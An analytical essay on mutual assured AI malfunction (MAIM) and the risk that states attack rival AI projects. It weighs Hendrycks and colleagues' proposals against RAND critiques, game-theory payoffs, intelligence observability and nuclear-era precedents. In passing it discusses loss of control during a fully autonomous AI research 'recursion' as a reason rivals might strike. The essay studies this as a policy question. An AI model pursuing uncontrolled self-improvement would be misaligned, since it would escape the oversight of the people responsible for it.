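Even if an AI project had a point of no return, a rival government would attack only if it recognized that point in time and decided that an attack was worth the consequences. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) predicted that powerful states would do both. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time. Their critics include several researchers at RAND, an American research organization that has also studied whether the race to advanced AI could start a war.

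### Mutual assured AI malfunction

Superintelligence means AI vastly better than people at nearly all mental tasks. Hendrycks and colleagues think a country that alone had it could quickly develop weapons that left its rivals defenseless, perhaps despite their nuclear arsenals. The rivals would also be in danger if that country lost control of the AI. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore expect rivals to disable such a project before it succeeds, by anything from covert sabotage to a military attack.

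Hendrycks and colleagues call this standoff mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction (MAD) of the Cold War. They expect governments to think this way in any case, and propose making the threats more predictable through graduated responses, inspections, talks about red lines, and data centers built far from cities.

In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) describe the general trigger for an attack as a bid for a "strategic monopoly". The most specific trigger is an "intelligence recursion", which they define as fully autonomous AI research and development, as distinct from today's AI-assisted research. On Anthropic's scale it would be level 5, the highest. They also think the risk of losing control during a recursion would justifiably alarm even a country's allies.

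The start of a recursion is useful as a trigger for an attack only if it leaves governments enough time to respond before superintelligence, which is the real deadline. David Abecassis, one of the critics, thinks the interval might be days or weeks, which would be too short. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections put it at months to years. Even if they are right, a rival might not notice that a recursion has started.

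Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) has been compared to America's "preemption" of Iran's nuclear program, though the usual word for that is prevention. Iran is also an awkward model for MAIM. The United States bombed Iran in June 2025 because Israel had opened the airspace, not because Iran had crossed a declared line, and the two countries were at war again eight months later.

Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that a bid for AI dominance could be considered an act of war, so that sabotaging it would be self-defense. This goes further than Israel's last-window argument, because Israel could at least cite Iranian threats and missile attacks, while a company training a model has not committed its government to attack anyone.

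### RAND's four variables

In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) reached a less alarming conclusion. They built on research about preventive war, including work by Bas and Coe, and examined three scenarios. The later RAND edition, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, has the same main findings. In *Import AI 430*, Clark (2025) quotes the four variables that Burdette and Demelash treat as decisive.

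A government has more reason to attack if it expects a rival's AI to change the military balance greatly, quickly and for a long time. The country that is behind can hope to catch up if AI spreads slowly through the economy and the armed forces, but not if AI systems rapidly improve themselves and their owner can use the results immediately.

An attack is more tempting if the rival's project depends on a few vulnerable sites. It would accomplish much less if the rival could continue elsewhere, or if several copies of the dangerous model already existed.

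The main risk of an attack is the war that might follow. RAND thinks leaders might take that risk if they expected to be at the mercy of an enemy committed to destroying them and believed they could avoid a general war, which could also destroy them.

A government gains less by waiting if conflict seems inevitable, either because it expects its rival to attack or because it expects intolerable demands once the rival is stronger. It can therefore tolerate less of a shift in power than a government that expects to live with a stronger rival.

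By this reasoning, an attack is most likely when leaders believe that AGI will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect rapid change and a lasting advantage for whoever builds it first. Burdette and Demelash still think the absolute probability of war is low.

All of this depends on what leaders believe. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, points out that explaining the importance of powerful AI to governments could make them more likely to attack, although he doesn't think withholding the explanation is an obvious answer. RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general*, which draws on the history of nuclear proliferation, concludes that uncertainty might make the pressure to act especially strong, or might discourage leaders from taking great risks over an unclear danger.

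Patell and Guest write that a rival might doubt that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States is about to get one, and that the United States would use it to threaten the rival's survival. Suppose a rival gives the first an even chance, and each of the others an even chance if the ones before it are true. The probability of the outcome it fears is then 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 12.5 percent. That is frightening, but attacking to prevent that outcome would mean accepting an immediate risk of nuclear war. Patell and Guest think some governments might accept that risk if they believed their survival was at stake.

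### Attacking to keep a monopoly

Burdette and Demelash also find that a preventive attack is more likely when a country is trying to preserve a monopoly on AGI than when its rivals are trying to prevent one. MAIM is mainly about the second case, in which the countries that are behind attack the leader. One plausible reason is that a country with AGI might also have the military advantages to attack successfully and limit retaliation.

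The nuclear record gives this finding some support. The United States and Israel, which carried out the four peacetime strikes and campaigns from Osirak onward, both had nuclear weapons, though Israel has never admitted it. Each time they were trying to stop another country from getting them. In 1967 Egypt planned to bomb Dimona, which would have been an attempt to prevent an Israeli monopoly, but it never did. But the United States had a nuclear monopoly in the late 1940s, and President Truman did not attack to keep it. Israel's advantage also came more from its aircraft and intelligence than from its nuclear weapons.

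### A game of mutual sabotage

A later RAND paper, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root 2026), is less reassuring. Philip Root models the United States and China as players in a Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each side does better by acting against the other even though both would be better off if neither did. The version below uses invented payoffs and lists the American result first.

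| | China holds back | China sabotages |
|---|---|---|
| **United States holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **United States sabotages** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

The United States and China each gain 1 by choosing sabotage, whatever the other does, so both end up with 1 instead of 3. Root finds that the situation gets worse when he adds possible "wonder weapons", repeated play and preemptive strikes. Shared dangers such as misuse or loss of control could create conditions for cooperation.

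The conclusion depends on how severe the retaliation would be. Suppose a saboteur in the example can expect retaliation that lowers its payoff by 2. Sabotaging a rival that holds back then yields 2 instead of 4, which is less than the 3 from also holding back. If both sides sabotage, each gets −1, which is worse than holding back. The dilemma disappears only if the penalty is large enough. Nuclear retaliation would be a very large penalty, but a country that sabotaged its rival secretly might expect to escape it.

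### What a rival could see

Jason Ross Arnold argues in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that governments may be unable to tell when a rival has become dangerous. Intelligence agencies can count chips and data centers, but progress also depends on algorithms, model designs and more efficient use of data. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that had needed much less money and infrastructure than leading American models. Senior officials from the Biden and Trump administrations said they were surprised.

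Arnold also worries that a breakthrough could come faster than analysts can interpret it, and that intelligence agencies would have to watch many laboratories at many sites. A government might use disinformation to understate its progress and avoid sabotage. Spying on a rival's project could also provoke the rival, which might mistake it for an attempt to steal secrets.

If the United States saw China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service, it might mistake this for a bid for superintelligence. It might also miss a new design that put China ahead. The United States made both kinds of mistake about China's first bomb, when it misjudged the plants at Baotou and Lanzhou.

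False alarms are a particular problem when the real event is rare. As an invented example, suppose there is a 1 percent chance in any month that a rival has begun a dangerous project, and that an agency would detect it 90 percent of the time but would also raise a false alarm in 5 percent of ordinary months. In 1,000 months, the agency would give about 9 correct warnings and 50 false ones, so only 15 percent of its warnings would be right. If it cut the false alarm rate to 0.5 percent, that share would rise to nearly two-thirds. A government might therefore need much better evidence than a single alarming report.

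Washington would probably find it harder to see such an event in China than Beijing would in the United States. American companies publish a good deal about their models, and Arnold describes their security as "shockingly lax". He thinks Chinese laboratories are much harder to infiltrate, although they provide some transparency by releasing models openly. A rival may also read too much into what American companies publish. According to Patell and Guest, Chinese military researchers treated the achievements of Google DeepMind, which built the Go-playing program AlphaGo, as an extension of American state power.

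Good access to a rival's project might also make an attack less necessary, because a government that could copy the rival's best model could narrow the gap without destroying anything. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that a country with a weak AI program, such as Russia, might prefer war if it lost hope of either stealing its rivals' best models or disrupting their work. By that reasoning, better security against theft could remove one alternative to an attack.

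### The dispute over red lines

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, criticized MAIM in the same month that Hendrycks and colleagues proposed it. Mazarr's later essay, *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, restates their main objections. It argues that the threat is not believable because neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. It also argues that intelligence about a rival's progress would rarely be good enough to justify a war, partly because there is no obvious threshold. And if both sides were always ready to attack over signs they could not interpret, they could create a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

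Hendrycks and Khoja reply that these dangers come from the race and would exist without MAIM. This is partly right, since poor information and sudden breakthroughs could tempt any frightened government to attack. But a declared policy of sabotage would give each side another reason to fear the other. The two camps disagree about whether agreed procedures would offset this fear.

Rehman and colleagues also doubt that the threat would deter anyone. They argue that a country would lose about as much by giving up its project as by having a rival destroy it, so it might as well continue. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that governments can tie the threat to especially risky methods, such as a recursion, which would push rivals toward safer ones. A developer that avoided those methods would then keep most of its program.

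A red line can be evaded, as Iran showed when it stayed under Netanyahu's by turning uranium gas into oxide. An AI developer could similarly evade a red line on fully autonomous research by keeping a few people nominally in charge. The line might still gain time, as Netanyahu's possibly did, but governments could not tell from it how close the developer was to superintelligence.

A vaguer red line would be harder to evade. Hendrycks and Khoja note that the United States has never defined exactly which cyberattacks would bring a nuclear response, and that nobody has taken down its power grid. This is weak evidence, because rivals have other reasons not to attack the grid. Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, worries that a confrontation over superintelligence could be more dangerous than the Cuban Missile Crisis, with much less clarity about the rules.

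### Whether to protect the data centers

RAND's researchers and the defenders of MAIM give nearly opposite advice on protection. RAND's study of preventive attack recommends data centers that are "dispersed, hardened, and redundant", so that AI development does not depend on a few sites. Frelinger and Mueller would add defenses against new weapons a rival's AI might produce. Hendrycks and Khoja want governments to avoid hardening that rivals could see as a drastic escalation, because MAIM works only while each side's projects remain vulnerable.

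*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, rivals could threaten them only with missiles, a situation it calls "dangerously unstable". A frightened government could then have to choose between doing nothing and going to war.

Moving to a protected site is also risky, because the work can create a deadline for an attack. Iran's move into the mountain at Fordow prompted Barak's warning about a "zone of immunity", but the mountain then protected the plant for thirteen years.

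Mazarr would combine protection with formal commitments by the United States and China not to attack each other's AI projects. He thinks superintelligence will arrive through many small steps and unevenly across fields, so neither side will face a single moment of defeat. Anthropic's recent acceleration is consistent with this view, since faster progress can still be gradual, but it leaves less time for the reassurance he proposes. Patell and Guest explain that promises may not be enough, because a country might keep its word while it is weak and break it once AI has made it much stronger, and a later government might have different aims from the one that made the promise.

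### Where the nuclear comparison holds

Attackers of nuclear programs often acted because they had discovered something or changed their beliefs, and governments could respond to AI projects in the same way. A leaked document or an outside evaluation could alarm a government more than the opening of a data center, just as the photographs from al-Kibar alarmed Israel.

Governments might also let a declared deadline pass without attacking. Hendrycks and colleagues write that superpowers "will not accept a large disadvantage in AI capabilities". Kennedy's adviser said much the same about a Chinese bomb, but officials later decided they could tolerate one. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra had reached the company's highest cyber danger level, and no government is known to have threatened an attack in response. That month the American and Chinese presidents were due to hold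 talks on AI governance.

Jacob Stokes of the Center for a New American Security, a former White House official, nevertheless urged the US government in 2026 to study ways of keeping China from reaching AGI first, including military strikes on data centers. He wanted agencies to work out in advance what intelligence would justify such measures, and to consider the risk of a general war. William Hartung, an arms analyst, called attacking data centers over their possible future use "the height of recklessness". Studying an attack need not make one more likely. Robert Johnson's 1964 study of the Chinese nuclear program helped persuade US officials not to attack it.

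Israel could destroy Osirak, a single reactor, in 80 seconds, but a country's AI industry has many data centers, and researchers could move their work to others if one were destroyed. Hendrycks and Khoja are right that frontier training still needs very large sites that are difficult to hide underground. But an attack might delay one project without stopping the country's progress, and the attacker would have to be willing to repeat it. Johnson objected to bombing China for the same reason.

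### Retaliation by a nuclear-armed rival

The biggest flaw in the nuclear comparison is the risk of retaliation. Iraq, Syria and Iran had no nuclear weapons when Israel and the United States attacked them. The United States and China both had large arsenals before their current AI projects began, so a strike on either country's data centers would hit the homeland of a nuclear power. The closest precedents are the Soviet threats against China in 1969 and the American threats against North Korea in 2017, and neither country carried out its threat. India suspended its plan to bomb Kahuta after a warning of much smaller retaliation, an attack on its reactors near Bombay.

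A government could have reason to hurry an attack as a rival nears its first bomb. But a leading AI project in a nuclear-armed country is protected by nuclear weapons from the start, and finishing a model or a data center adds little to that protection.

Hendrycks and colleagues offer one reason a government might still hurry. If superintelligence could neutralize a rival's nuclear forces, the rival might want to attack while its own weapons still deterred retaliation. Its deadline would then depend on how long its arsenal remained useful. This is possible in principle, but the rival would have to believe both that its deterrent was about to fail and that it was strong enough to deter a response until then.

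Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that MAIM doesn't depend on retaliation, since a country disrupts its rival's project without waiting to be attacked. This leaves open whether the victim would retaliate. A saboteur has most reason to worry about that if it attacks openly. Covert action is easier to imagine, and several covert attacks on nuclear programs did not start a war, including the explosion near Toulon and the Stuxnet attack on Natanz. A government acting in secret would not need to announce a last chance, so outsiders might never learn which event had determined the timing of its attack.

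### The data centers bombed in 2026

In March 2026, soon after its war with the United States and Israel began, Iran bombed Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. No AI milestone is known to have influenced the attack. Iran had told the Security Council that it would strike American bases and assets, and Amazon is an American company that rents out computing power. The attack resembled Iraq's bombing of Bushehr in the 1980s, which was part of a wider campaign against Iran's economy.

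A country already at war may treat data centers as ordinary targets, which is different from starting a war to stop an AI project. Iran risked less by hitting data centers in the Emirates and Bahrain than China would by bombing one on American soil, because neither Gulf country has nuclear weapons and Iran was already fighting the United States. If companies move more of their most important computing to countries without nuclear weapons, they will give up some of the protection that nuclear deterrence provides at home.

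If the United States and China were already at war over something else, such as Taiwan, either country would take on less additional risk by attacking a data center in the other's homeland, though the danger of nuclear escalation would remain. The 1967 crisis similarly reduced the additional risk of Egypt's plan to bomb Dimona.
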